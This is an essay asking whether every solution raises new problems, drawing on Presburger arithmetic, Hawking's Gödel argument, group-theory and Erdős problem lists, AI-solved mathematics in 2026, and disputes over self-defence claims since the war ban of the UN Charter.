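Finding a procedure that decides Presburger arithmetic raised a new question, because nobody could ask for the fastest procedure before knowing that there was one. The language of Presburger arithmetic cannot describe procedures, so Fischer and Rabin needed the theory of computation, which is not closed, to study that question. Someone who solves a closed subject can therefore find more to ask by stepping outside it.

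The claim that solving problems must always create new ones is weaker than it sounds. In noughts and crosses, both players can force a draw, and a computer can quickly list every possible game. We can still ask how many games there are, but the same list gives the answer. As with Rescher's telephone directory, the questions that remain are ones nobody has much reason to ask. New problems kept arising in Presburger arithmetic, partly from the subject itself and partly from its practical uses for programmers, such as checking that a program never reads beyond the end of a list.

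### Hawking's argument about physics

If physicists write their theories in mathematics, Gödel's theorem might seem to rule out a final theory of the kind Weinberg hoped for. Hawking drew roughly this conclusion in 2002, after changing his mind. White (2002), in *The End of Physics?*, recalls that Hawking asked in his inaugural lecture at Cambridge, at the start of the 1980s, whether the end of theoretical physics was in sight, and that he was still optimistic a decade later.

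Hawking first argues that because a physical theory is a mathematical model, there are physical questions it can't answer if some mathematical results have no proof. His example is Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. A prime number of wooden blocks can't form a rectangle, except as a single row, so the question becomes whether we can always divide an even number of blocks, greater than 2, into two such piles. Hawking adds that this isn't the kind of unpredictability he means, because we can find out by trying for any particular number of blocks.

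He was right to set it aside, as Antihydra shows. The machine's complete laws fit in a table with twelve entries. We can use them to work out its state after any number of steps, yet we don't know whether it will ever halt. These laws meet Hawking's own definition of a complete set, which is one that would in principle let us predict the future from the present. A final theory of physics could likewise leave mathematicians with endless questions about its consequences and still be final.

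His main argument is that we and our theories are part of the universe we are trying to describe. A physical theory therefore refers to itself, as Gödel's statement does, so we might expect it to be inconsistent or incomplete. But self-reference alone does not cause incompleteness. An English grammar written in English describes its own sentences. Gödel's theorem requires a formal theory in which certain statements about proofs can be neither proved nor disproved, and our being part of the universe doesn't give a physical theory that property.

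Hawking also argues from physics that storing information takes energy, energy has mass, and too much mass in one place collapses into a black hole. He and Jacob Bekenstein found that the information in a black hole is proportional to its surface area, and he takes this as a limit on how much information any region can hold. If so, nobody can specify the state of the universe at every point or predict the future with unlimited accuracy. This argument is serious, but it doesn't depend on Gödel's theorem. It limits how much detail people can record, but the laws themselves might still be few and short. Hawking also says that even a theory that respected the limit would be incomplete, but for this he relies on physicists' experience with earlier theories and on "the analogy of Godel's theorem".

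Franzén's *Gödel's Theorem: An Incomplete Guide to Its Use and Abuse* (2005) warns against reasoning of this kind. If physicists ever wrote a final theory as a formal system, it would probably include enough arithmetic for Gödel's theorem to apply. The theory would then leave some statement about whole numbers undecided, but the theorem would not show whether it left out anything about particles, forces or stars. Franzén also objects to people applying the theorem to any body of thought they call a system, since the theorem is about formal axioms and rules of proof.

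Hawking ends by saying he is glad the search will never finish, because Gödel ensured there would always be work for mathematicians and he expects string theory's successor to do the same for physicists. He is right about mathematicians, provided they find the questions worth asking, as those who study Busy Beaver numbers clearly do.

### Which premise makes the pattern necessary

Arithmetic has endless questions because its language can describe what any computer program will do. In any subject with that power, no list of true axioms that a computer could produce can answer every question. This holds for any being that reasons from such a list, however intelligent, because the proof assumes nothing about human minds. This result is the closest thing to a proof of Popper's view.

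The surplus premise, that each answer must open another question, fails for Presburger arithmetic, Tarski's real numbers and checkers. Rescher's principle also fails there, since anyone who accepts Presburger's axioms has already accepted enough to determine the answer to every question in the subject. Working out one of those answers cannot open a new question. It is therefore false that every solution in every subject raises new problems within that subject.

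Deutsch might correctly reply that proofs can contain mistakes and that a computer that checks proofs can have faults. Blanchard and colleagues had experts check whether their proof could rely on a bug in the checking software, and they put the statement of the result and its definitions in a 121-line file for people to inspect. But Deutsch's claim requires every solution to contain an error, and if Presburger's proof is correct, it contains none.

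Neither kind of theorem applies to subjects that have no fixed axioms. Physicists don't know whether nature's laws are finite in number, and no result in logic can settle the question. The rule against war is even further from a formal theory, since no procedure can determine from its wording which uses of force count as self-defence.

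## What the record of research shows

To find out how often a solution leads to a new problem that anyone wants to solve, we have to look at what researchers have done, because we can't work it out by logic. In several fields they have kept lists of open problems for years, and economists and others have measured how much effort each advance takes.

### How to count open problems

Anyone with a good list of open problems can count *s*, the number solved over some period. Counting *r*, the number of new problems, is much harder, because it includes only those that arose from the solutions. Someone would have to find the questions researchers posed after each solution and check whether they could have posed them without it. I know of no field in which anybody has done this.

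The people who keep a list of problems decide how long it is. A curator with more time finds more problems, and a committee asked for a hundred questions produces a hundred. An old problem can also look new when it is reworded.

A good example comes from linear programming, which finds the best plan within a set of limits, such as the cheapest diet that contains enough vitamins. Each limit corresponds to a flat side of a solid, usually in many dimensions, and the standard simplex method moves along the solid's edges from corner to corner. In the 1950s Warren Hirsch conjectured that a path of at most *n* − *d* edges joins any two corners of a solid with *n* sides and *d* dimensions. For example, a cube has six sides and three dimensions, and its opposite corners are three edges apart. Francisco Santos disproved the conjecture in 2010 by constructing a solid that needs 1.05(*n* − *d*) edges.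 As Huiberts (2026) recounts in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, researchers then turned to the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which allows longer paths, up to some polynomial in *n* and *d*, such as *n*²*d*.

Mathematicians were already working on the question of a polynomial bound before Santos, so his result made it more pressing but did not make it possible to ask. Their reason for wanting an answer was also the same. *Circuit Diameter of Polyhedra is Strongly Polynomial* (2026) notes that Hirsch's bound would have explained why the simplex method usually takes so few steps, and that a polynomial bound would have partly explained this. The problem is therefore mostly a displaced one, and a list that dropped Hirsch's conjecture in 2010 and added the polynomial one would have shown a replacement even though little had changed.

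Daniel Stoljar argues in *Philosophical Progress* (2017) that something similar makes philosophy look worse than it is. He thinks philosophers have solved many of the questions of the seventeenth century and moved on to successor problems about the same topics, so they seem to be stuck on the old ones. The chapter *An Argument for Optimism* concentrates on "boundary problems", in which several claims each look plausible but cannot all be true. The claims concern what it takes for statements of some kind to be true, knowable or understood, and the mind–body problem is one of his examples.

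In a simplified version of that problem, a philosopher in 1650 might have believed that matter consists of parts that only push one another, that nothing built from such parts could think, and that people are made of matter and do think. Physicists have since dropped the first claim, which removes the conflict. But a similar problem arises when we ask how nerve cells produce thought. *An Argument for Optimism* treats past solutions of this kind as evidence of progress. *Is There Progress in Philosophy?*, a reply to Stoljar, objects that he avoids the historical evidence and that some controversies about the mind are essentially unchanged since the seventeenth century.

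Stoljar can be right about progress even if successor problems do not count as new. A philosopher in 1650 and one today both want to know how thinking fits into the physical world, so they share one problem in two forms. Philosophers could solve a version of it every fifty years and still have one open problem at the end of each century.

### Two lists in mathematics

The longest record comes from group theory, a branch of algebra. In 1965 M. I. Kargapolov suggested at a meeting in Kourovka that the participants publish their unsolved problems. Khukhro and Mazurov's *Unsolved Problems in Group Theory. The Kourovka Notebook* is the 21st issue of the resulting collection, published in 2026 with 150 new problems. More than 500 people have contributed to the collection. Group theorists have solved over three quarters of the problems in the first two issues. Problems in the first issue are numbered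 up to at least 87, and only 20 of them are still listed as open.

The whole list has nevertheless grown, because mathematicians pose new problems faster than they solve old ones. *Where the questions come from* (2026), an online catalogue of open problems, counts 1,151 in its September 2026 edition, more than ten times as many as in Kargapolov's first issue. The true total is higher, because the catalogue leaves out every problem with even one answered part.

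The solutions did not necessarily produce the new problems, since the notebook began with participants at one Soviet meeting and now takes problems from all over the world. Some new problems also grew out of problems that nobody had solved. Problem 2.78, in the second issue, defined several kinds of whole number by means of finite groups and asked whether two of these kinds contain infinitely many numbers. Problem 3.57, in the third issue, asked how some of these numbers are distributed. Problem 2.78 is still open, so 3.57 grew out of its definitions and not out of a solution.

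Solutions can also remove other problems from the list. Khukhro and Mazurov say they dropped a few at the request of the people who had posed them, because the problems were ill-conceived or no longer topical. One reason they give is the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups. Once mathematicians knew all the building blocks, some questions about what they might be were no longer worth asking.

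Sometimes a solution closes a question without raising another. *On Some Problems from the Kourovka Notebook* (2026) solves eight problems, including one from 1969 that asked whether a certain kind of group exists. *On Some More Problems from the Kourovka Notebook* (2026) solves others with the help of AI, and reports that several needed only a finite computer search, a suitable reference or a short argument. Its authors write that they would be pleased if any of their solutions prompted further work, which suggests that they had probably not yet found new problems in them.

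The other list began more recently. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed problems throughout his career and offered money for many of the solutions. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at Manchester, began to collect them in early 2023 because, according to Quanta Magazine, he found it hard to keep track of which had been solved and which had been forgotten. Willems (2026), in *Erdős problems in the AI era*, follows the collection from one database update to the next:

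| | September 2025 | 17 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems listed | 992 | 1,221 |
| Solved | 352 | 576 |
| Not solved | 640 | 645 |

In thirteen months the maintainers marked 177 listed problems as solved, yet the number of unsolved problems rose by five. It rose because contributors added 229 problems to the list, about 175 of which were still open. Erdős had posed them before 1996, so they could not have arisen from solutions found in 2025 and 2026, and the rise is not evidence that solving problems creates new ones. Without the additions, the number of unsolved problems would have fallen to about 470.

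The figure of 177 is also less exact than it looks. Bloom (2026) remarked in an online discussion that it is partly "a matter of taste" when a problem counts as solved, for instance when someone has proved a statement for all sufficiently large numbers but not for the small ones. The maintainers also reversed six earlier decisions. They count three problems as unsolved although the usual axioms of set theory can neither prove nor disprove them, and another curator might reasonably consider those three settled.

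The problems also vary in difficulty and importance. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reports a test of five AI systems on 68 of the 652 problems open in August 2026, which Bloom chose for their difficulty and mathematical interest. With a budget of $300 per problem, the best system solved 3 percent. Epoch AI (2026), the research group behind the test, reports Bloom's estimate that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre. The number of important open problems therefore fell much less than the total suggests.

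### Lists drawn up by committees

Outside mathematics it is often unclear what a solution would look like. In 2009 William Sutherland and a large group of colleagues published *One Hundred Questions of Importance to the Conservation of Global Biological Diversity*. They collected 2,291 questions from 761 people, voted on them by email, and chose the final 100 at a two-day workshop, where they merged and rewrote many. The number 100 was fixed in advance.

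Jucker, Wintle and colleagues reassessed the same hundred questions a decade later in *Ten-year assessment of the 100 priority questions for global biodiversity conservation* (2018). They rated each question for relevance and for effort, which they measured by the number of review articles about it, but did not try to count how many had been solved. Some highly relevant questions had received little attention, especially those about rivers and lakes, how the structure of societies affects people's dealings with nature, and whether conservation measures work. These ratings show where research is lacking, but they give no value for *s* or *r*. Ecologists can learn a great deal about whether protected areas save species without ever settling the question.

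The journal *Science* published a list of 125 questions in 2005 to mark its 125th anniversary, and another list of 125 in 2021 with Shanghai Jiao Tong University to mark the university's 125th. Because the anniversaries determined the totals, their being equal is not evidence that sixteen years of research made no difference.

Individual questions are more informative than the totals. One question on the 2005 list was whether scientists could predict how proteins fold. A protein is a chain that folds into a particular shape. Since 2020, DeepMind's program AlphaFold has predicted the final shape of most proteins well, but it does not show the steps by which the chain gets there. Biochemists have been asking about those steps since the 1960s, so AlphaFold made an old question stand out more. But it also raised new questions, such as why the program does badly on some proteins.

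### Mathematics in 2026

AI systems settled several famous problems in the past few months, which provides an unusually fast test of the pattern. OpenAI's models showed that the number of arithmetic steps needed to multiply two *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers grows as *n*^2.25, when many mathematicians had expected *n*². Bill Gasarch notes in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) that the proof that nobody can do better covers circuits that add, subtract, multiply and divide whole numbers in one step, but not Boolean circuits, which work on single bits. The result therefore raised a new question, since nobody had reason to ask whether 2.25 also holds for Boolean circuits before it was proved for the others. The disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture seems to have raised fewer questions. Huiberts calls it "the end of an era" and thinks it has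 little practical relevance, partly because the smallest solid in the proof has about 10^(10^19) dimensions. Programmers also use versions of the simplex method that slightly alter the limits, and she and her colleagues had already shown that a method of this kind is fast. Kalai reports in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News on Linear Programming* (2026) that experts are planning an online seminar to study the results, so new questions may follow.

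Many mathematicians are more worried about a shortage of good problems. Hugo Duminil-Copin told reporters that "All the avenues of research I had are now gone", according to Japan Today's *AI challenges maths by solving the unsolvable*, and Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) describes "a desperate search for fresh ideas". Tao (2026), one of the best-known living mathematicians, wrote in September that people were using up good open problems in a non-renewable way. He compared mathematics to a country short of drinking water but surrounded by ocean, since anyone can ask for some absurdly distant digit of π, but few such questions would teach us anything. In his October lecture *Math 2.0*, he nevertheless said that most problems at the frontier remain unsolved even after massive computation, and that the frontier will always expand. These statements are consistent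 if the scarce problems are those that are both promising and within reach. Tao adds that a mere rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off an AI-powered rush to solve it, which gives mathematicians a motive to keep promising ideas to themselves.

### What it costs to learn more

Lists cover only the problems somebody wrote down. Other researchers have tried to measure the progress of whole fields and have often found that each further step takes more work.

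Rescher proposed a simple formula for this, the law of logarithmic returns. If *I* is the amount of information people have and *K* is their knowledge, meaning information that they have organized into a system, then

*K* = log *I*

On a base-10 logarithmic scale, a field with 1,000 separate findings has 3 units of knowledge, one with 10,000 has 4, and one with a million has 6. Each extra unit takes ten times as much information as the last. Doubling knowledge from 3 units to 6 takes a thousand times as many findings, because doubling a logarithm means squaring the number inside it. A review of Rescher's *Epistemetrics* (2006) in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews says that doubling knowledge takes four times the information, but that is true only for a field with exactly four findings.

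Suppose the number of findings doubles every fifteen years. It then grows tenfold about every fifty years, and knowledge rises by one unit over the same period, so knowledge grows linearly while information grows exponentially.

There is some evidence that the number of papers grows faster than the range of topics they cover. In *Quantifying the cognitive extent of science* (2015), Staša Milojević analysed the titles of 20 million articles in physics, astronomy and biomedicine. She counted the distinct phrases in equal-sized samples from different years, so that a year with more papers would not automatically appear to cover more topics. The range of topics did not rise and fall with the number of papers, and large teams covered a narrower range than small teams in the same number of articles. Santo Fortunato and colleagues concluded in *Science of science* (2018), a survey of such studies,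 that the number of papers grows exponentially while the range of topics grows linearly.

But counting phrases does not measure knowledge, and the reviewer of Rescher's book complains that Rescher, too, uses "knowledge" in several senses. The reviewer also doubts that progress always makes a subject more complicated, since a new concept can remove old complications, and suggests electromagnetic theory as a possible example. The discovery that light is an electromagnetic wave let physicists treat optics, electricity and magnetism as one subject. A law about the volume of literature can easily fail to reflect an advance like that.

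In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues measured research productivity by dividing the rate at which a technology improves by the number of researchers working on it. Engineers have doubled the number of transistors on a computer chip about every two years for decades, but by the 2010s this took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Bloom and his colleagues estimate that research productivity in the American economy as a whole halves about every thirteen years.

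Much depends on measuring progress in percentages. Forty years of doubling every two years multiplies the number of transistors on a chip by about a million, so each engineer in the 2010s added vastly more of them than an engineer in the 1970s. Percentages suit economists, who want to explain steady growth, but are less obviously right for judging whether discoveries are running out.

Even if research does require increasing effort, that would not settle the dispute about new problems. Researchers might need more effort because they have solved the easy problems and a fixed stock is running out, which is roughly what Horgan expects, or because each solution leads to deeper and harder problems, as Deutsch expects. Either would produce the same rise in effort. That trend may also be about to change, at least in mathematics, where a few hundred dollars of computing can now solve some problems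 that had been open for decades.

Making problems easier to solve does not necessarily widen the range of questions scientists study. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu, Li and Evans, 2026) examined 41.3 million natural science papers, using a language model to identify those that relied on AI. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations. But the range of topics they studied was 4.63 percent smaller, and they engaged with one another's work 22 percent less. This is probably because AI works best where data is already plentiful, so its users concentrate on established topics.

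The narrowing is small, and scientists who took up AI early may already have differed from the others. Most of the papers also predate AI systems that can carry out research tasks on their own. Still, the result shows that scientists can produce many more answers without asking about more things, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that questions multiply automatically as answers accumulate.

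### How many problems arise from each solution

The Erdős list has gained almost exactly one open problem for each one solved, but its curators found the new problems in old papers, so the ratio doesn't measure how many problems the solutions created. The Kourovka Notebook has gained new problems faster than it has lost old ones, but nobody has traced which of them came from solutions. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026), a review of mathematical papers that made substantial use of AI, identifies 717 records of named open problems, 36 of which concern problems first posed in 2026. So mathematicians are still posing problems, and AI users take some of them up within months. But about 95 percent of the records concern older problems, and the survey doesn't count how many new problems each answer prompted.

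The record therefore supports the claim that solutions often lead to new problems. Gasarch's question about Boolean circuits and the question of how penicillin makes bacteria burst are equally clear examples. The number of *known* open problems in group theory has also grown over sixty years of steady success. But there is no good evidence that every solution leads to a new problem, and some solutions of problems in the Kourovka Notebook appear to have led to none. I don't think any of these lists can confirm that more problems arise than people solve, because all of them mix new problems with old ones that someone finally wrote down.

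The number of new problems depends heavily on whether people look for them. Erdős was unusually good at finding them. *Erdös' Problems on Graphs*, a website based on a book by Fan Chung and Ron Graham, quotes his hope that his favourite problems were "acorns". Solving them might take new ideas, which would lead to more general results and then to further problems, so that "the cycle of life in mathematics continues forever". The cycle continues only if somebody notices that a new idea has wider uses and asks about them. A computer search that finds the right example may answer a question without producing such an idea.

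No list can include problems that nobody has noticed yet. If mathematicians start keeping their best questions private, as Tao fears, the published lists will also miss many that people have noticed, and a shorter list could mean more secrecy rather than fewer problems.

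## Outlawing war and the dispute over self-defence

After governments outlawed war, any government that still wanted to fight had to explain why its war was self-defence. Governments therefore could not ignore this new question in the way mathematicians can ignore one that nobody finds worth their time. This makes the ban a good test of whether moral advances create new problems as discoveries do.

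### When war was lawful

In May 1846 President James Polk asked Congress to recognize that the United States was at war with Mexico. He said that Mexican troops had shed American blood on American soil and that Mexico had not paid for earlier injuries to American citizens. The following year Abraham Lincoln, a new congressman, demanded that Polk name the exact spot, since both countries claimed the land where the fighting began. The dispute mattered to American politicians but did not affect whether the war was lawful, because states could then lawfully fight over unpaid debts. Britain, Germany and Italy blockaded Venezuela for that reason in 1902.

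The word "defensive" did matter under some treaties. Italy had promised to help Germany and Austria-Hungary if others attacked them, and in 1914 it stayed out of the war, arguing that its allies were the attackers. But this concerned only Italy's promise, and anyone who thought Austria-Hungary the aggressor could still accept its right to go to war.

### The Pact and the Charter

Fifteen states signed the Kellogg–Briand Pact in Paris on 27 August 1928. The Pact, officially the *General Treaty for the Renunciation of War* (1928), is named after Frank Kellogg, the American secretary of state, and Aristide Briand, the French foreign minister. The parties condemned war as a way to settle international controversies, renounced it "as an instrument of national policy", and agreed to settle all their disputes peacefully.

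The two main articles do not mention self-defence, but the governments had discussed it beforehand. In a note that June, Kellogg told them that every nation was free to defend its territory and that "it alone is competent to decide" when it had to. Britain added that it kept its freedom of action in certain regions where it had a special and vital interest. Lawyers still disagree about whether such statements limited the governments' obligations or only interpreted them, a question Takó (2023) examines.

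Japan soon showed how little this arrangement ruled out. When its army seized Manchuria in 1931, the Japanese government called the operation self-defence. A League of Nations commission rejected the claim a year later, and Japan left the League. Neither Japan nor China declared war, and since the Pact renounced "war", a government could argue that an undeclared campaign was not war.

The United Nations Charter closed that gap in 1945. Article 2(4) prohibits "the threat or use of force" against other states, whatever a government calls it. There are two exceptions. The Security Council can authorize force, and under Article 51 a state may defend itself or another state "if an armed attack occurs", until the Council has taken the measures necessary to restore peace. A state acting in self-defence must immediately report its actions to the Council.

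The ban removed most of the reasons governments could give for fighting, but not their motives. Under the ban, Polk could have dropped his complaint about debts and kept his claim that Mexico had attacked. A government today that wants territory, a weaker rival or a different regime next door has to choose its justification in the same way. Governments with very different motives therefore all claim self-defence, and people who would once have argued about debts, borders and treaties now argue about what self-defence means.

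This would matter less if someone other than the state claiming self-defence decided whether the claim was good. Many murder defendants also claim self-defence, but a court decides whether they are right. Between states, that decision falls mainly to the Security Council, whose five permanent members can veto any finding against themselves or their friends. According to *In 2018-19, cleavages widen over self-defence reported to the Council* (2019), an update to a reference work on the Council's procedure, the Council had explicitly rejected a claim of self-defence only once. The update also quotes a 1946 commentary on the Charter, which predicted that Article 51 would depend in practice on the good faith of the states using it.

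### Attacks that have not begun

The oldest dispute about Article 51 is whether a state must wait for an attack to begin before defending itself. Just Security's *The United Nations in Hindsight* (2025) reports that the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 states, reaffirmed in January 2024 that states must wait. A smaller group, mainly the United States and its allies, holds that a state may strike first if an attack is imminent.

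Lawyers on both sides refer to a case from long before the ban. In 1837 rebels against British rule in Canada held an island in the Niagara River, and an American steamer, the *Caroline*, carried supplies to them. A British force crossed to the American shore at night, set the ship on fire and sent it drifting towards the falls, and at least one American died. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Britain accepted this standard and argued that it had met it. Britain needed a justification because the two countries were at peace and wanted to stay so. While war was legal, people could therefore dispute the meaning of self-defence only in cases of raids and other force that governments did not want to call war.

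The case for allowing a first strike is that no state should have to suffer an attack that may be fatal, especially a nuclear one, before it can respond. The case against is that outsiders can usually see whether an attack has happened, but claims that an enemy is about to attack rest on intelligence that governments keep secret. Webster's standard is meant to keep such claims rare. It excludes preventive war, in which a state attacks because an enemy may become dangerous in future.

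The Council's only rejection concerned a strike of this kind, Israel's 1981 bombing of Osirak, an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which the Council condemned unanimously. The United States voted in favour and stated that a country's military capacity to injure another did not in itself justify force. Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* (2026), by a lawyer who has helped draft American letters to the Council, maintains that the US government has never adopted the theory of preventive self-defence.

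### Armed groups in other countries

The *Caroline* was also supplying rebels, not a foreign army. This second difficulty became much more prominent after al-Qaeda's attacks on the United States in 2001. The "unable or unwilling" doctrine covers attacks by a group operating from a state that took no part in them. It allows the victim to use force in that state without its government's consent if the government cannot or will not stop the group. The United States relied on the doctrine in 2014 when reporting its strikes on Islamic State in Syria. Chachko and Deeks (2016), in *Which States Support the 'Unwilling and Unable' Test?*, wrote that a growing number of states accepted it.

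Without a rule like this, people who live next to a failing state may have no lawful protection if the Council does nothing. But the state that wants to strike also decides whether its neighbour is unable or unwilling. In *Mexico's position paper on the interpretation and application of Article 51*, Márdero Jiménez (2025), Mexico's envoy to the United Nations, reported that at least thirteen states had notified the Council since 2014 of military action that, in Mexico's view, went beyond Article 51. Mexico had proposed discussing the article in a UN committee that works by consensus, but a minority of states, all of which had invoked the doctrine, blocked the proposal.

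Some states take positions in between. At a meeting in 2021, Austria said force was permissible if the other state harboured or substantially supported the group, or had lost effective control of the territory. Australia supported the doctrine without such conditions. China said the other state had to consent.

Such claims of self-defence also encourage others. When Turkey began an operation in northern Syria in January 2018, it said it was defending itself against terrorists. Syria's representative complained that the Security Council's failure to stop the American-led coalition from abusing Article 51 had allowed Turkey to use the same pretext.

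### How grave an attack must be

In the 1980s the United States armed and trained the contras, rebels who were fighting the government of Nicaragua, and laid mines in Nicaraguan harbours. It argued that it was defending El Salvador, whose own rebels had received weapons through Nicaragua. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986) the International Court of Justice rejected this argument. The judges held that only the gravest uses of force are armed attacks. A state that sends armed bands across a border commits an armed attack if their actions are as serious as an armed attack by regular troops. Mere frontier incidents and supplying rebels with weapons are not armed attacks.

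The distinction stops governments from answering a border skirmish with an invasion. But a state can exploit it by doing repeated harm while keeping each incident below the threshold. Judge Robert Jennings objected in his dissent that it was dangerous to define self-defence so strictly when the United Nations could not be relied on to use force on a victim's behalf. The US government has never accepted the threshold, and holds that any unlawful use of force may justify self-defence. In August 2019, for example, it told the Council that an American warship had acted in self-defence two weeks earlier when it destroyed at least one Iranian drone that had come within "a threatening range". It is doubtful whether the Court would have called the drone's approach an armed attack.

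A government can also get round the threshold by adding up incidents, and the longer the period it covers, the easier the threshold is to meet.

### Letters to the Security Council

States have to report self-defence to the Council, so there is a written record of how often they claim it. *Quantum of Silence* (Lewis, Modirzadeh and Blum, 2019) catalogued more than 400 such communications from the founding of the United Nations in October 1945 to the end of 2018, or between five and six a year. Mexico counted at least 78 invocations of Article 51 between 2021 and January 2025, nearly twenty a year.

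The comparison is rough, since Mexico may not have counted in the same way as the Harvard researchers, and United Nations membership has grown from 51 states to 193. Several letters may also concern the same conflict. Turkey sent four of the eight clear reports that the Council received from the beginning of 2018 to November 2019. Still, the procedural update also found an increase over an earlier period, with more reports between 2001 and 2019 than in the previous 55 years.

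The number of letters shows how often governments choose to justify force in this way, not how often they use it, and the rise could partly reflect better reporting. In 2019 a departing Israeli chief of staff said that Israel had struck Iranian targets and Iran's allies in Syria and Lebanon "thousands" of times, but Israel had sent the Council no self-defence report since 2006. Also in 2019, India bombed a training camp in Pakistan and called the strike "non-military pre-emptive action".

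The Council also doesn't discuss every letter. Its annual reports for 2020 to 2023 list 22 that it never took up at a meeting. *Silence and the Use of Force in International Law* (Lewis et al., 2019) points out that other states often don't know about these letters, because nobody routinely tells them. Scholars have nevertheless treated the silence of other states as evidence of what the law permits, usually in favour of a wider right to use force. In this way, repeated claims may change the rule even if few states agree with them.

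### The claims of 2025 and 2026

Just Security's survey of 2025 covers most of the cases below. The last column gives the main objection to each claim.

| Date | Use of force | Justification | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | India strikes targets in Pakistan | A terrorist attack in Kashmir in April | India sent no formal report to the Council |
| 13 June 2025 | Israel attacks Iran | The threat of imminent Iranian attacks | Israel did not show that an attack was imminent |
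| 22 June 2025 | The United States bombs three Iranian nuclear sites | Defence of Israel and of American interests | The American letter named no Iranian armed attack on Israel |
| July 2025 | Thailand and Cambodia fight along their border | Each claims self-defence | They cannot both have been defending themselves against the other's defence |
| 2 September 2025 | The United States strikes an alleged drug boat in the Caribbean | States in the region were unable or unwilling to stop the threat | Drug smuggling is not an armed attack |
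| 9 September 2025 | Israel strikes Hamas leaders in Qatar | The attack of 7 October 2023 and those that followed | Qatar had not attacked Israel |

In its *Letter dated 27 June 2025 from the Chargé d'affaires a.i* (2025), the US Mission to the UN reported that the United States had exercised the right of collective self-defence and had also "advanced vital United States interests in eliminating Iran's nuclear programme". Before 1928, a government could have given the second reason without claiming self-defence.

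The dispute became much larger in 2026. On 28 February the United States and Israel began a war on Iran with close to nine hundred strikes in twelve hours, killing the Supreme Leader and many senior commanders. In its letter of 10 March, the American government again claimed to be defending Israel and itself. It argued that the imminence of the Iranian threat must be judged in light of decades of Iranian conduct, and listed incidents going back to the hostage crisis of 1979. Just Security's analysis of the letter objects that any right to respond to the hostage crisis had lapsed long ago, and that the administration showed no evidence of an imminent attack. The letter also relied on attacks by groups that Iran supports, such as Hamas, without explaining why these legally counted as attacks by Iran. The American ambassador, Waltz (2026), wrote that the Iranian regime had refused to negotiate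 in good faith, but Omani mediators had said just before the war that technical talks would resume the following week.

Iran also invoked Article 51, as L'Orient Today reported. Khachatryan (2026), in *The Best Available Self-Defense*, argues that Iran's claim was sound at first because the American and Israeli attack was unlawful. Had the attack been lawful self-defence, Iran would have had no right of self-defence against it. But Iran then struck a gas complex in Abu Dhabi and a hotel in Dubai, although the United Arab Emirates had not attacked it. It also mined the Strait of Hormuz and later reportedly charged ships millions for passage. The United States blockaded Iranian ports in April, hours after talks had collapsed, and offered to lift the blockade if the strait was reopened. Khachatryan objects that force can be necessary to stop an attack but not to improve a bargaining position.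 In July Iran struck three tankers during a ceasefire, and the United States bombed Iran that night. Khachatryan considers the bombing a reprisal, which would make it illegal.

The Council could not settle any of this. In March it voted 13 to 0, with China and Russia abstaining, to demand that Iran stop attacking the Gulf states and Jordan. The resolution did not mention the attack that started the war, and the United States could have vetoed one that did. A 60-day ceasefire memorandum lapsed in August without a permanent settlement, according to Scripps News' *US-Iran 60-day ceasefire agreement expires with no permanent deal in sight* (2026). In November Iran's foreign minister was still arguing in the press that future risks alone do not justify self-defence, as EconoTimes' *Iran's Araghchi Challenges U.S. Legal Case for Feb. 28 Strikes* (2026) reports.

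Khachatryan thinks that both sides had gone back to a practice older than the Charter, in which each state defends its interests as it sees fit, and had kept only the vocabulary of Article 51. If he is right, much of the present dispute is the same disorder that existed before the Charter.

### Why states stopped declaring war

Governments can also avoid the question by denying that they are at war. When American forces seized President Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela in January 2026, Washington called it a law-enforcement operation to arrest a fugitive, according to UN News (2026). Chatham House's *The US capture of President Nicolás Maduro* (2026) described it as a significant violation of the Charter and clearly not self-defence. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, it both called the invasion a "special military operation" and sent the Council a letter citing Article 51.

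Formal declarations of war and peace treaties have become rare. Until the late 1940s, half of all wars between states began with a declaration and seven in ten ended with a treaty, according to *The Human Condition and the Laws of War* (2018), the Toynbee Prize Foundation's interview with the political scientist Tanisha Fazal. Fazal, who studied the change in *Wars of Law* (2018), attributes it to the growing number of laws governing conduct in war. By declaring war, a state openly accepts that these laws bind it, and its soldiers and leaders may then be prosecuted for breaking them. Global Observatory's *Where Have All the Peace Treaties Gone?* (2013) describes the same incentive for states to call wars "police actions" or counterterrorism.

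Irajpanah and Schultz (2021), in *Off the Menu*, argue that states stopped declaring war because war itself had been banned. Once war was illegal, a declaration was at best pointless, and at worst it suggested that a government had extreme aims. Fazal's explanation also has a legal difficulty, because the Geneva Conventions of 1949 apply to any armed conflict between states, declared or not. Avoiding a declaration therefore offers a government little protection in court, though it may still help politically. It is impossible to tell from the timing which explanation is right, because states adopted the UN Charter and the Geneva Conventions within four years of each other.

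On either account, a reform that made war less acceptable also made it harder to tell when a war began and ended. This is a side effect, since governments stopped declaring wars in response to the new rules. But Fazal's own explanation would make it a side effect of the rules on how to fight rather than of the ban on fighting.

### Did conquest decline?

The legal scholars Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro argue in *The Internationalists* (2017) that the Pact changed the world despite the war that followed it. When war was a lawful way to enforce claims, a conqueror could gain legal title to land. After the Pact, states began to refuse to recognize conquests, as the United States did with Manchuria in 1932. They compared territorial conquests over two centuries. ISSF's *Roundtable XXI-15*, a scholarly discussion of the book, gives their main result as one conquest every ten months between 1816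 and 1928, and barely one every four years after 1945.

Critics accept the long-term fall but question the date. War on the Rocks' *The False Dawn of International Law* gives the yearly rates from the book:

| Period | Conquests per year |
|---|---|
| 1816–1928 | 1.21 |
| The next 20 years | 1.15 |
| After 1948 | 0.26 |

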